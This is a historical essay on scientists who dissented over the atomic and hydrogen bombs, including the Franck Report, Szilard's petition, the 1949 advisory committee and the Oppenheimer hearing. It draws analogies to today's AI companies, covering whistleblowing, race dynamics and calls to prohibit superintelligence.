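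Holdren, in *Retrospective*, calls Rotblat the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds. Because he was under orders to keep quiet, his example couldn't influence anyone else during the war. He moved into medical physics and helped found the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed disarmament. He and Pugwash shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995.

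### The Franck Report

Most of the open dissent came from the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago. It had largely finished its main tasks by 1945, so its staff had time to talk about the postwar world, although the army had ordered them to meet only in twos and threes (Byers 2002, *Physicists and the 1945 Decision to Drop the Bomb*). In June, seven of them, led by the refugee physicist James Franck, wrote a report for Stimson. The group included Leo Szilard, who had campaigned for secrecy in 1939.

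*The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) first explained why the United States could not rely on its lead in atomic weapons for safety. Foreign scientists knew the basic physics, and the Soviet Union was bound to have uranium somewhere. Franck and his colleagues expected other countries to need three or four years to overcome the American head start. The Soviet Union took four. A larger arsenal would not give much protection either, because an enemy might be tempted to strike first and American industry was concentrated in a few large cities.

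The committee then considered how the world should learn about the bomb. It argued that a surprise attack on Japan might ruin any chance of international control, because nobody would trust a country that had secretly built such a weapon and suddenly used it. If control was possible, the committee recommended first demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island, with representatives of the United Nations watching. If Japan then ignored an ultimatum, the United States could use the bomb with the approval of the United Nations and of its own public. If control was impossible, the committee opposed even a harmless demonstration, because it would start an arms race, and recommended keeping the bomb secret for as long as possible.

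Franck took the report to Washington on 12 June. According to the Nuclear Museum's *The Franck Report* (2017), one of Stimson's aides falsely told him that Stimson was out of town, so he left it with an assistant. Arthur Compton, who directed the Chicago laboratory, attached a note complaining that the committee had not mentioned the lives the bomb might save. Byers points out that the committee had mentioned them, though only to argue that other considerations might outweigh them.

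The report also came too late. On 1 June the Interim Committee, a group of officials and science administrators Stimson had appointed to advise on atomic policy, had recommended using the bomb on Japan as soon as possible and without warning. Nobody knows whether Stimson read Franck's report. Its main drafter, Eugene Rabinowitch, later said that the Chicago scientists had felt "surrounded by a kind of soundproof wall".

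### The advisory panel and the Chicago poll

The Interim Committee's Scientific Panel consisted of Compton, Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi and Ernest Lawrence. On 16 June 1945 the panel advised against a demonstration in *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* (Compton, Lawrence and colleagues, 1945). They could think of none that was likely to end the war, and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". They added that scientists had no special competence in political or military problems. The panel was hardly neutral, since all four members had leading roles in the project and Compton had criticised Franck's report four days earlier.

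The panel had good reasons for not recommending a demonstration. The bomb might fail, and the Americans expected to have only two or three by early August. But the invasion of Japan was not due until 1 November, which left time to try a demonstration and still bomb a city if Japan fought on. Delay would also have risked more deaths, though, because the war was killing people all over Asia every week.

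The panel also advised telling Britain, the Soviet Union, France and China about the bomb before using it and inviting their suggestions, but officials ignored most of this advice. The Interim Committee agreed to raise the matter with Stalin at the Potsdam conference in July. James Byrnes, the new Secretary of State, and Churchill both opposed saying much. At Potsdam, Truman walked over to Stalin without his own interpreter and mentioned a powerful new weapon. Oppenheimer thought this was "carrying casualness rather far".

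In July Compton arranged a secret poll of the Chicago scientists. Daniels (1945), in *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists*, reported 150 votes, from about two thirds of the academic staff in the sections that took part:

| Option | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Use the bomb in whatever way would end the war fastest at least cost to American forces | 23 | 15% |
| Give a military demonstration in Japan, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
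| Give a demonstration in the United States with Japanese observers, then a new chance to surrender | 39 | 26% |
| Demonstrate the bomb publicly but don't use it in the war | 16 | 11% |
| Keep the bomb secret and don't use it in the war | 3 | 2% |

Kenneth Nichols, the army colonel who ran the project's main district, added the first two options together and concluded that 61% of the scientists favoured using the bomb on Japan in a military setting. Adding the second and third options is just as reasonable and shows that 72% wanted a demonstration followed by a chance to surrender. These totals are hard to interpret because "a military demonstration in Japan" could mean an explosion over an empty naval base or over a town with a barracks. The clearest result is that only 15% chose the first option, the closest to the Interim Committee's advice.

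### Szilard's petition

Szilard had been trying to reach the President since March, when he wrote a memorandum on the dangers of an arms race. Albert Einstein wrote to Roosevelt to ask for a meeting, but Roosevelt died on 12 April with the letter unopened on his desk. Truman's staff sent Szilard to Byrnes, who was about to become Secretary of State. Byrnes thought that having the bomb would make the Russians "more manageable".

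In July Szilard started a petition. In the cover letter (1945) he sent to other laboratories, he noted that people condemned ordinary Germans for not protesting against Nazi crimes, and argued that the project's scientists would have less excuse for staying silent. Critics of the first draft persuaded him to soften it. The final version, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945), has 70 signatures, including Szilard's. The signers asked Truman not to use the bomb unless he had published surrender terms and Japan had refused them. Even if Japan refused, they asked him to weigh the moral responsibilities before deciding.

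Howard Gest, a young chemist at Oak Ridge who signed a petition there related to Leo Szilard's, traced the papers through the National Archives decades later. In *The July 1945 Szilard Petition on the Atomic Bomb*, he counts about 150 signers across all versions. At Los Alamos, Oppenheimer persuaded Edward Teller not to circulate Szilard's petition.

Szilard's colleagues pressed him to use official channels, so on 19 July he gave the petition to Compton. Compton passed it to Nichols, and Nichols sent it to Groves on 25 July, the day the army issued the order to bomb. Groves delivered it to Stimson's office on 1 August, while Truman was still abroad. (Ord writes that the petition went through Byrnes, but the archive documents support Gest's account.) An officer in the War Department later recorded why it was not sent on: the proper authorities had already settled the question, the scientists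 had been able to speak through the Scientific Panel, and the President was out of the country. The panel, however, had disclaimed any political expertise.

Groves was meanwhile looking for grounds to act against Szilard. *Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard* (1945) shows that he had written to Lord Cherwell on 4 July for information about Szilard. Officials later drew up lists that sorted the signers into "Important" and "Not Important" and gave the dates many of them had left the project. Gene Dannen, who published the lists, infers that the army used them for retaliation, and Ord writes that Groves fired many signers. That is plausible, though the project was shedding staff after the war anyway. When Szilard tried to publish the petition, Groves had it classified as secret, and it stayed secret until 1958. The officer who replied to Szilard guessed that it was classified because readers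 might conclude there had been dissension in the project.

### Why so few left

Scientists in the laboratories believed in the German threat for longer than the evidence justified. The Franck Report of June 1945 said its signatories had lived in "constant apprehension" until the last day of the European war, months after Goudsmit found evidence in Strasbourg that Germany was not close to building a bomb. Rotblat was unusually well placed to hear that the threat had been overestimated because he lived for a time with Chadwick. Compartmentalisation therefore kept other scientists from hearing the news most likely to make them reconsider their work.

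By the time the news spread, the work had its own momentum. Richard Feynman later said, with some regret, that in the rush to finish he forgot to think about why he had joined. Rotblat's colleagues most often told him that they wanted to find out whether the bomb would work, and that the debate about its use could wait until after the test. Others expected it to save American lives, and some feared for their careers. Rotblat thought that most scientists had no moral scruples and were content to let others decide. This was his own impression, given forty years later, and he had not been free to discuss his decision with them.

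Some scientists also trusted the officials in charge. Compton admired Groves as a model patriot and believed that American power was the best available means of keeping the peace. Even those who had doubts could assume that someone higher up was considering the question, because the rule against discussing policy implied it. In March 1945 Groves told a senior War Department official that he had heard of nobody flinching from using the bomb, and that flinching would make a mess of everything, including the reputations of those who had authorised the work.

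Leaving would also have achieved little. The project had enough people to replace almost anyone, and the Chicago scientists, who objected most, had the least work left to withhold.

### Civilian control, and the failure of international control

After Hiroshima, the scientists could at last argue in public. Groups at Chicago, Oak Ridge and Los Alamos joined to form what became the Federation of American Scientists, and Rabinowitch and others founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. *The Natural Business of a Scientist* (Drueding, 2004) describes most members of the movement as former Manhattan Project workers.

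The scientists' first target was the May–Johnson bill, which the War Department backed in October 1945. It would have let serving military officers run atomic energy and imposed heavy penalties for security breaches. Oppenheimer, Fermi and Lawrence endorsed it, but many younger scientists went to Washington to oppose it. They briefed members of Congress, who knew almost nothing about the subject and welcomed the help. Senator Brien McMahon introduced a rival bill, and in August 1946 Truman signed an act that gave control to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission.

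The victory had limits. The new law made information about atomic weapons secret from the moment anyone produced it, and the commission's main business was making more bombs. The scientists had also won with help from powerful allies, eventually including Truman.

In March 1946 a group under Dean Acheson of the State Department and David Lilienthal, with Oppenheimer as its leading scientist, proposed a detailed plan for international control. An international authority would own the world's uranium and do all dangerous atomic work. No nation would be allowed its own enrichment plant, so inspectors would not have to judge whether one was peaceful. In June the financier Bernard Baruch presented a revised version to the United Nations, with punishments that no great power could veto. The United States would keep its bombs until the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted a ban and the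 destruction of existing bombs first, and the two sides never reached an agreement.

Hatz reports two explanations for the plan's failure. Zaidi and Dafoe blame Cold War tension, worries about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and domestic politics. Boudreaux stresses Soviet fear of American dominance and contrasts the plan with the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, which became possible once both superpowers were vulnerable and wanted to keep other countries from getting nuclear weapons.

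If secrecy did much of the damage, an earlier and franker approach might have helped, as Bohr predicted. If Stalin objected to American superiority itself, he would probably have refused in 1944 too. The second explanation, Boudreaux's, seems stronger because Stalin wanted his own bomb, but an early approach was still worth trying because it risked little.

### Did the dissent matter?

Early warning and access to the President weren't enough when the people in power disagreed. Bohr reached both Roosevelt and Churchill a year before the first test. Gest recounts that Ralph Bard, the navy's under-secretary and a member of the Interim Committee, dissented from the advice to use the bomb without warning and argued to Truman in person that the naval blockade had made an invasion unnecessary. Lateness and secrecy could explain why the Franck Report and the petition had no effect, but not why Bohr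 and Bard failed.

On another reading, dissent shaped the institutions that followed. The Chicago discussions gave the postwar movement many of its members and arguments, and Franck's committee had already suggested rationing uranium ore and tracking every pound mined. The movement won a domestic law and founded some durable organisations, but it failed to stop the arms race it most wanted to prevent. The scientists had most influence where they could speak openly to politicians who were still undecided, as they could with Congress in 1945 much more than with the Interim Committee.

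### Dissent in AI companies

Unlike Rotblat and Szilard, AI researchers can resign without explaining themselves to an intelligence officer, publish their objections and join a competitor. But resigning may just move the work elsewhere. The founders of Anthropic left OpenAI partly over disagreements about safety, and their company now competes with OpenAI to build the most advanced models.

On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, released a statement whose signers call Anthropic "not a safe AI company". As The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), they object that Anthropic warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it. The organisers also cite Anthropic's decision in February to drop its unilateral commitments to pause. They counted more than 1,000 signatories within a week, including the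 computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker.

Pearl, Pinker and the other signers had the public audience that Szilard lacked, and they spoke while investors were considering Anthropic's shares. But Szilard's signers were working on the bomb and had something to lose, whereas Pearl and Pinker are academics. Their fellow signers range from safety researchers to people who want AI development to go faster, so the group may agree on little besides Anthropic's conduct.

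Insiders run a greater risk. On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on sensitive information, according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026). The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, the outside evaluator, and replied that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the firings had discouraged open disagreement. OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

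The atomic cases are a reason not to accept either account without evidence. The file on Rotblat shows that security officers can build a false case against a troublesome colleague, but Klaus Fuchs was leaking secrets from the same laboratory. To know who is right, outsiders would need to see what the three researchers shared and what OpenAI's rules allowed.

Money also discourages dissent in a way it didn't at Los Alamos. AI researchers often hold shares worth far more than their salaries and sign confidentiality agreements. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had threatened to take back shares that departing employees had already earned unless they promised never to criticise the company. OpenAI dropped the practice after the report. Yet AI companies depend on a small number of people whom rivals are eager to hire, which gives staff more bargaining power than the Chicago scientists had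 in 1945. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within days. Nobody has yet shown that such a threat would work as well for a safety demand.

The law now gives AI employees some protection. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, bars developers of the most advanced models from retaliating against staff responsible for safety who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the act. It also requires the larger companies to set up an internal channel for anonymous reports. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, was written to cover a wider range of workers and to stop companies from using contracts to waive the protection. The European Union's AI Act extended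 the bloc's whistleblower rules, from August 2026, to cover reports of breaches of the act. Those rules can protect someone who goes public, for instance if the authorities have failed to respond.

California's act protects reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company. It does not list outside evaluators such as METR, so it would not clearly protect a researcher who told METR something their employer objected to.

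## The decision to build the hydrogen bomb, 1949–1954

In October 1949 the American government's senior advisers on atomic energy opposed developing the hydrogen bomb, which would be far more powerful than the atomic bomb. Unlike the scientists who had built the atomic bomb and then objected to its use in 1945, they objected before anyone knew how to make the weapon. They had access to secret information, but President Truman overruled them three months later.

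### A bomb with no upper limit

A fission bomb splits heavy nuclei, whereas a hydrogen bomb also gets energy by fusing light ones. The main fuel in the designs of 1949 was deuterium, the heavy form of hydrogen found in heavy water. Deuterium fuses only at hundreds of millions of degrees, so physicists planned to ignite it with a fission bomb. They also expected to need some tritium, a still heavier form of hydrogen that ignites more easily but has to be made in reactors.

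Fission bombs have a practical size limit, because designers must keep the fuel from forming a critical mass until the moment of firing, which gets harder as they add fuel. Deuterium has no critical mass and was cheap. Once a fission bomb could ignite it, only the carrying capacity of the aircraft or ship delivering the weapon would limit the size of the explosion.

The government's advisers expected the hydrogen bomb, which they called the "Super", to release 100 to 1,000 times as much energy as an atomic bomb and to devastate 20 to 100 times the area. The area grows more slowly than the energy because much of the blast goes upwards. The radius of destruction grows roughly with the cube root of the energy, so a thousandfold increase in energy multiplies the radius by about 10 and the area by about 100.

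### The advisory committee's report

Truman announced on 23 September 1949 that the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb. On 5 October Lewis Strauss, one of the five members of the Atomic Energy Commission, urged his colleagues to respond with an intensive effort to develop the hydrogen bomb, then known as the Super. The commission consulted its General Advisory Committee, which Robert Oppenheimer chaired.

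The General Advisory Committee (1949) met on 29 and 30 October, with eight of its nine members present. None of them supported a high-priority programme to develop the hydrogen bomb, but they supported other work on nuclear weapons. They recommended making more fission material and more bombs for battlefield use, and they backed tests of the "booster", a fission bomb that uses a little fusion fuel to burn more efficiently.

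The committee gave the Super a better than even chance of working within five years. But it thought only a full test could show whether a design worked, so nobody could explore the weapon without building it. Its members agreed that an all-out effort would be wrong at that moment, but disagreed about what the United States should promise.

Six members, including Oppenheimer and James Conant, the president of Harvard, wanted an unconditional commitment never to produce the Super. They warned that it "might become a weapon of genocide". They thought American atomic bombs would be enough to retaliate if the Soviet Union built one anyway. They also hoped that American restraint would set an example.

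Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi signed a separate opinion. They called the Super "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light", but they tied American restraint to a pledge by other nations. They thought such a pledge could work without inspectors, because the United States would probably detect a prohibited test from outside the country conducting it.

Glenn Seaborg, the absent member, had written to Oppenheimer that he deplored the prospect of the Super but couldn't conclude that the country should hold back.

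### The case for building it

Edward Teller had worked on the Super since 1942 and was its most consistent supporter. He told Fermi in 1945 that if the weapon was possible, scientists could only delay it by some years (Galison and Bernstein, 1989, *In Any Light*). Most of the other scientists changed their minds at least once. Ernest Lawrence opposed the Super on moral grounds in late 1945 but campaigned for it in 1949. Fermi and Oppenheimer, who opposed it in 1949, had supported work on it in 1947. The scientists were therefore less firmly divided into two camps than the later quarrel between Teller and Oppenheimer suggests.

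Strauss's *Letter to President Harry S Truman* (1949) argued that the United States should never give up a weapon that an enemy could reasonably be expected to have. He doubted that "a government of atheists" would hold back on moral grounds, and thought that a Soviet project might already be well advanced. He added that if the United States renounced the Super and later changed its mind, Moscow might take the reversal as a sign of hostile intent.

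Senator Brien McMahon gave the most detailed rebuttal of the committee in *Chairman of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (McMahon) to President Truman*. He asked why the Super should be singled out if it could do no more than existing bombs, and argued that if it was a new order of weapon, its military value had to be large. He calculated that it would take about 143 fission bombs to match one Super that destroyed 1,000 square miles. He also saw no moral difference between one huge explosion and many smaller ones that killed as many people.

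McMahon had found a real but answerable tension in the committee's argument. By his own figures, Moscow covered about 120 square miles and Leningrad about 110, and opponents of the Super could find few other Soviet cities large enough to need one. The United States had more big cities, several of them reachable by ship. The Super could therefore greatly increase the damage the Soviet Union could do to the United States, while adding little to American striking power against the Soviet Union. That is a good reason to prefer that neither side had it, but not to let the Soviet Union have it alone.

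### Truman's decision

The commission was divided. Its chairman, Lilienthal, sent Truman its advice on 9 November in *Development of a “Super” Bomb* (1949). He and two colleagues opposed the Super. One of those colleagues, Henry Smyth, argued that a decision to wait would be easier to reverse than one to go ahead at full speed. Strauss and Gordon Dean wanted to approach Moscow secretly about arms control first, and to build the weapon if that failed.

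Truman then asked three officials for a recommendation: Lilienthal, Secretary of State Dean Acheson and Defense Secretary Louis Johnson. The Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949) advised Johnson that it would be "intolerable" for the Soviet Union to have the weapon and the United States not to. McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, wrote in The New York Review of Books in 1982 that the Joint Chiefs had persuaded Truman by 19 January 1950, before the three officials had reported.

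The three officials saw Truman on 31 January. He asked whether the Russians could build a hydrogen bomb, and everyone nodded. "In that case," he said, "we have no choice." The meeting lasted seven minutes, and he did not read the supporting analysis. Klaus Fuchs had confessed to spying four days earlier, too late to affect the decision.

In his public *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb*, Truman (1950) said only that he had told the Atomic Energy Commission "to continue its work" on all atomic weapons, including the hydrogen bomb. In March he secretly ordered an all-out effort to develop it.

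### What secrecy left out

Few people took part in the debate, and some of them lacked basic facts. George Kennan, the State Department's head of policy planning, did not know how many atomic bombs the United States had or how powerful they were. A senator mentioned the Super on television on 1 November, but hardly anyone noticed for almost three weeks. When well-informed articles appeared in January, Truman hurried to decide before a public argument could force a decision on him.

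Both sides had asked for public discussion. The commissioners told Truman it was necessary and desirable, and McMahon wanted him to put the issue to the United Nations. Lilienthal and McMahon each expected openness to help his own side.

Secrecy restrained opponents of the hydrogen bomb more than its supporters. The advisory committee kept its report to itself and did not lobby, which Rabi later regretted. McMahon, Strauss, Teller and Lawrence pressed the case for the bomb in Congress, the Pentagon and the White House.

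Bundy thinks that Truman chose correctly between the two options he saw, but that he should have seen a third. The United States could have proposed a ban on testing hydrogen bombs, which would have needed no inspectors on Soviet soil and would have allowed theoretical work to continue. Fermi and Rabi had nearly suggested this. There is no record that anyone asked them to explain their idea, or that Acheson studied it.

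McMahon had dismissed it as "a mere paper pledge". He had heard that distant instruments would not pick up the deuterium and tritium from a test, although he admitted that the blast of a full-sized Super would be hard to miss. The commission believed that the United States could detect a first Soviet test. The detection of the Soviet atomic bomb in 1949 and the hydrogen-bomb tests of the 1950s support the commission's view.

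### Would the Soviet Union have held back?

Soviet physicists began calculations on a hydrogen bomb in 1946. Andrei Sakharov joined a second group in 1948 and within months proposed a design that surrounded fusion fuel with layers of uranium. Documents released in the 1990s show that Stalin's government ordered work to build it on 26 February 1950, less than four weeks after Truman's announcement. Truman did not start the Soviet programme, though the timing of the order suggests that he may have hastened it.

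Fuchs had given the Soviets early American ideas, but these were probably of limited use. According to a 2025 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Hans Bethe's secret 1952 history shows that the Americans soon found that nearly every important assumption Fuchs knew of was wrong.

Sakharov wrote in his memoirs that nothing could have dissuaded Stalin and his secret police chief, Lavrenty Beria, from going ahead with the hydrogen bomb, and that they would have seen American restraint as a trick or a weakness and exploited it. He later became the Soviet Union's best-known dissident, so he had no reason to flatter its leaders or the American advocates of the bomb. Soviet scientists had nothing like Oppenheimer's committee. In a passage reproduced on Sakharov.space, Sakharov recalls that the use of the weapon was "entirely outside our control".

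This is strong evidence against the majority's hope that the Soviet Union would follow an example. It is weaker evidence about a test ban, under which the United States would have resumed its programme as soon as it detected a Soviet explosion. Even so, Stalin might well have refused a ban, because it would have frozen the contest while the Americans were far ahead in fission bombs, much as the Baruch Plan would have done.

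### York's case for waiting

A separate question is whether the United States could have afforded to stop alone. Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, argued in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975) that it could. His case depends on what each side tested and when:

| Date | Country | Test | Energy, as TNT |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1952 | United States | "Mike", the first true hydrogen bomb design | 10 million tons |
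| November 1952 | United States | "King", a very large fission bomb | 500,000 tons |
| August 1953 | Soviet Union | A bomb that used some fusion fuel | A few hundred thousand tons |
| March 1954 | United States | "Bravo", a design suitable for aircraft | 15 million tons |
| November 1955 | Soviet Union | First true hydrogen bomb | A few million tons |

People who count the Soviet test of August 1953 as a hydrogen bomb conclude that the Americans won by only nine or ten months. York doesn't count it, because it was no more powerful than King and its design could not be enlarged indefinitely. *Sakharov's H-bomb* (1990), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, likewise puts the true gap at three years.

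York imagined that the United States had followed the committee's advice, improved its fission bombs and begun a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb only after the Soviet test of August 1953. At the pace of the real programme, it would have tested one by April 1956. Faster computers might have brought that forward to September 1955. In the worst plausible case, the Americans would have been about five months behind the Soviets. Building a large stock of weapons takes years after a first test, so a few months would hardly have mattered. By common estimates, the United States had more than 1,000 nuclear weapons in 1953 and the Soviet Union about 120.

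York thought a better outcome was more likely. If Soviet scientists had not learned from Mike that a much larger bomb was possible, and perhaps had no fallout to analyse, they might have taken until 1957 or 1958 to build one. The fallout probably didn't help them. Sakharov recalled that his colleagues collected snow to look for traces of Mike, but that a chemist absent-mindedly poured the sample away. Knowing that the Americans had succeeded may have helped more, since Soviet physicists found the design for a true hydrogen bomb about a year and a half after Mike.

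York's timetable also has a weakness on the American side. Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found the design that made Mike possible in 1951, while Teller and his colleagues were finishing calculations for George, an experiment the government had ordered in response to the first Soviet atomic bomb. A more restrained programme might not have included George, and the design might then have been found later.

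Bundy accepts York's technical case but thinks no president could have survived politically if the United States had held back and the Soviet Union had then tested first. Truman also did not have York's chronology when he decided. His advisers' estimates ranged from Strauss's suspicion that the Soviets were nearly finished to the committee majority's doubt that they would succeed within a decade. The Soviets took six years. Waiting would have looked risky in January 1950, even though it looks reasonably safe given what we now know.

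### The attempt to postpone the first test

Vannevar Bush saw the first American test as the last chance for a ban. In 1952 he served on a State Department panel on disarmament. *Minutes of Meeting With the Panel of Consultants on Disarmament* (1952) also lists Oppenheimer and Allen Dulles, then deputy head of the CIA. Bundy was the panel's secretary.

The panel favoured delaying the Mike test and seeking an agreement under which neither side would test a hydrogen bomb. Each country could check the other's compliance from a distance, as Fermi and Rabi had suggested. Mike was due three days before a presidential election, so a delay would also have left the decision to the next president, who would have to deal with the results.

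Bush took the case to Acheson but not to Truman. By then Teller and Ulam's design had made success likely. In *Intensification of the Thermonuclear Weapons Program*, William Foster, the acting defence secretary, wanted officials to reassess the effort in light of "recent developments". Acheson would not try to stop a programme with so much technical and political support. Truman disliked even the suggestion of waiting until after the election, because he thought waiting would let politics affect national security. The Mike test went ahead on 1 November and destroyed the small island where it took place.

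Oppenheimer later admitted that the new design had affected the scientists' judgement. He called the design "technically sweet" and doubted that his committee would have written in the same tone in 1949 if it had known what physicists learned by early 1951. The committee had presented its objection as mainly moral, but its members had found it easier to oppose a weapon that might not work.

### The Oppenheimer hearing

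In November 1953 William Borden, a former aide to McMahon, wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was "more probably than not" a Soviet agent. President Eisenhower cut off Oppenheimer's access to secrets. Strauss now chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, and its general manager, Kenneth Nichols, the officer who had handled Szilard's petition in 1945, signed the charges. Most of the charges concerned Oppenheimer's communist friends and relatives before and during the war, but the last was that he had opposed the hydrogen bomb and discouraged others from working on it.

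A three-man board heard evidence on Oppenheimer's security clearance for nearly four weeks in April and May 1954. Teller testified that he would "feel personally more secure" if public matters were in other hands. The FBI had been tapping Oppenheimer's conversations with his lawyers and passing reports to Strauss. The board found Oppenheimer loyal, but voted two to one against restoring his clearance, partly because his conduct over the hydrogen bomb had been "disturbing". Its chairman, Gordon Gray, said he was not punishing an opinion. But Bundy points out that Gray also wanted advisers to be genuinely convinced that the country needed the strongest possible offensive forces, and that Eisenhower would not have met this requirement.

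The commission upheld the result by four votes to one, with Smyth dissenting. The majority dropped the hydrogen-bomb charge and relied on Oppenheimer's associations and on lies he had told security officers in 1943. He admitted the lies, but the government had known about them for years and continued to trust him until he had powerful enemies.

It is hard to measure how far the case against Oppenheimer silenced later advisers. Galison and Bernstein note that Conant's opposition to the Super may already have lost him the presidency of the National Academy of Sciences, and many physicists shunned Teller for his testimony. Yet after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, Eisenhower brought scientists, including Rabi and Bethe, into the White House, and they helped argue for a test ban. The scientists had regained influence, but it depended on a president who wanted their advice.

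Oppenheimer died in 1967. In December 2022 Jennifer Granholm, the energy secretary, annulled the Atomic Energy Commission's 1954 decision to revoke his security clearance. She found that the commission had broken its own rules and treated him unfairly.

### The Manhattan Trap

Truman assumed that if the Soviet Union could build the weapon, the United States had to. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) challenge the same inference about superintelligence. They grant two assumptions made by advocates of a race: that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and put survival first. They argue that if both are true, a race is extremely dangerous even for the winner.

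A rival that expected to lose its nuclear deterrent might attack before the project was finished. A decisive advantage would require AI to improve very fast, which would leave little time to learn how to control it. Anyone who controlled such a system could dominate their own country as well as foreign ones, so an American victory might end the democracy the race was supposed to protect.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two states face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers to hold back as long as the other does. They illustrate it with these payoffs, where higher numbers are better:

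| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | US 10, China 10 | US 0, China 2 |
| **US races** | US 2, China 0 | US 1, China 1 |

If China holds back, the United States gets 10 by holding back too and 2 by racing. If China races, the United States gets 0 by holding back and 1 by racing. If the United States thinks China will hold back with probability *q*, holding back is worth 10*q* on average and racing is worth 2*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + *q*. Holding back is better whenever *q* is above 1/9, about 11%. This is why Katzke and Futerman think verification would not need to be close to perfect.

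Advocates of racing see a prisoner's dilemma instead, in which racing is better whatever the other side does. *Against racing to AGI* represents their view with payoffs of 4 for racing alone, 3 for mutual restraint, 2 for a race and 0 for holding back alone. The main disagreement is therefore about whether a state would be better off racing alone than under mutual restraint. Someone who thinks superintelligence would be easy to control, and that rivals wouldn't dare attack, will probably think it would.

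The 11% threshold also depends on the payoff for being the only one to hold back. Katzke and Futerman set this at 0, only slightly worse than a race, but they also assume that a state regards being at a rival's mercy as the worst possible outcome. If the payoff were −100, the game would still be a trust dilemma, but the United States would need to be about 93% sure of Chinese restraint. That is much closer to how the Joint Chiefs saw the hydrogen bomb.

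In an example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States thinks there is a 10% chance that it would lose control of its own superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States doesn't. If it regards those outcomes as equally bad, it will build. To change that decision, an agreement would have to cut the second risk below 10%.

### Can anyone verify restraint?

Katzke and Futerman don't expect arms control to work for AI in general, because its civilian and military uses are almost indistinguishable. They are more hopeful about superintelligence, since a project to build it would need the largest data centres, which satellites can see. Whistleblowers, outside auditors and controls built into chips could also help to verify compliance. They concede that verification would be harder if developers could spread training over many sites or use much less computing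 power.

A pledge not to build superintelligence would be harder to verify than the pledge Fermi and Rabi proposed for the hydrogen bomb. A country had to test a hydrogen bomb to know that it worked, and other countries could detect the test, but a developer can test an AI system inside a building without anyone outside noticing. Companies are also already building enormous data centres for commercial reasons, so an inspector who finds one doesn't know whether its chips are serving customers or training a superintelligence. Verification would probably require access to the chips or to the people running them, and governments may refuse that for fear of exposing other secrets.

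### The call to prohibit superintelligence

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published a one-sentence statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The signers would lift it only if there were strong public support and broad scientific consensus that the work could be done "safely and controllably". More than 100,000 people have signed, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, and political opponents such as Susan Rice and Steve Bannon.

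Neither the United States nor China has adopted a prohibition, though the two governments have agreed to discuss superintelligence. The leading companies have continued their work, and METR's findings about Anthropic suggest that at least one has sped up. The institute's 2023 call for a six-month pause did not stop any leading developer either.

The signers have the public hearing that Fermi and Rabi never had, but they do not explain in their statement how a ban would work or how scientists could agree that superintelligence was safe before anyone had built it. Researchers can experiment on weaker systems, but those might behave differently from stronger ones. Oppenheimer's committee had a similar problem, since only a full test could show whether the Super would work. The need for a test did, however, give governments an obvious stopping point just before it. AI developers improve their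 systems step by step, so a government would have to choose a stopping point and persuade its rivals to accept the same one.

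## Allied attacks on German and Japanese atomic work, 1942–1945

If a rival won't agree to hold back, a government can try to stop it by force. During the Second World War, Britain and the United States repeatedly attacked German atomic work, and American bombs also fell on a Japanese atomic laboratory. This is the only case in which great powers have attacked the atomic work of other great powers, and the two sides were already at war.

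The Axis powers never deliberately attacked the American project. They came closest in March 1945, when a Japanese balloon bomb drifted by chance into a power line that fed the plutonium reactors at Hanford and briefly shut them down.

| Date | Allied attack or plan | Kind of target | Result for atomic work |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1942 | Glider raid on the Vemork heavy-water plant | Bottleneck | None |
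| February 1943 | Sabotage of the Vemork plant | Bottleneck | Production stopped for five months |
| November 1943 | Bombing of the Vemork plant | Bottleneck | Germany gave up production there |
| February 1944 | Sinking of a ferry carrying heavy water | Bottleneck | Most of the cargo lost |
| February 1944 | Bombing of Berlin | Laboratory, perhaps by chance | Two institutes moved south |
| December 1944 | Plan to shoot Werner Heisenberg | Scientist | None |
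| March 1945 | Bombing of the Oranienburg uranium works | Bottleneck | Works wrecked |
| April 1945 | Bombing of Tokyo | Laboratory, by chance | Uranium enrichment equipment burned |

### The heavy-water plant at Vemork

The Norwegian company Norsk Hydro made fertiliser at Vemork, near the town of Rjukan. It got the hydrogen it needed by passing an electric current through water, which produced heavy water as a by-product. A ton of ordinary water contains only about 150 grams of heavy water. According to *The Race for Norwegian Heavy Water, 1940-1945* (Njølstad, Grimnes and colleagues, 1995), production was therefore practical only for a company that already split water on an enormous scale, and Norsk Hydro had the world's largest plant for this because it had the cheapest electricity in Europe.

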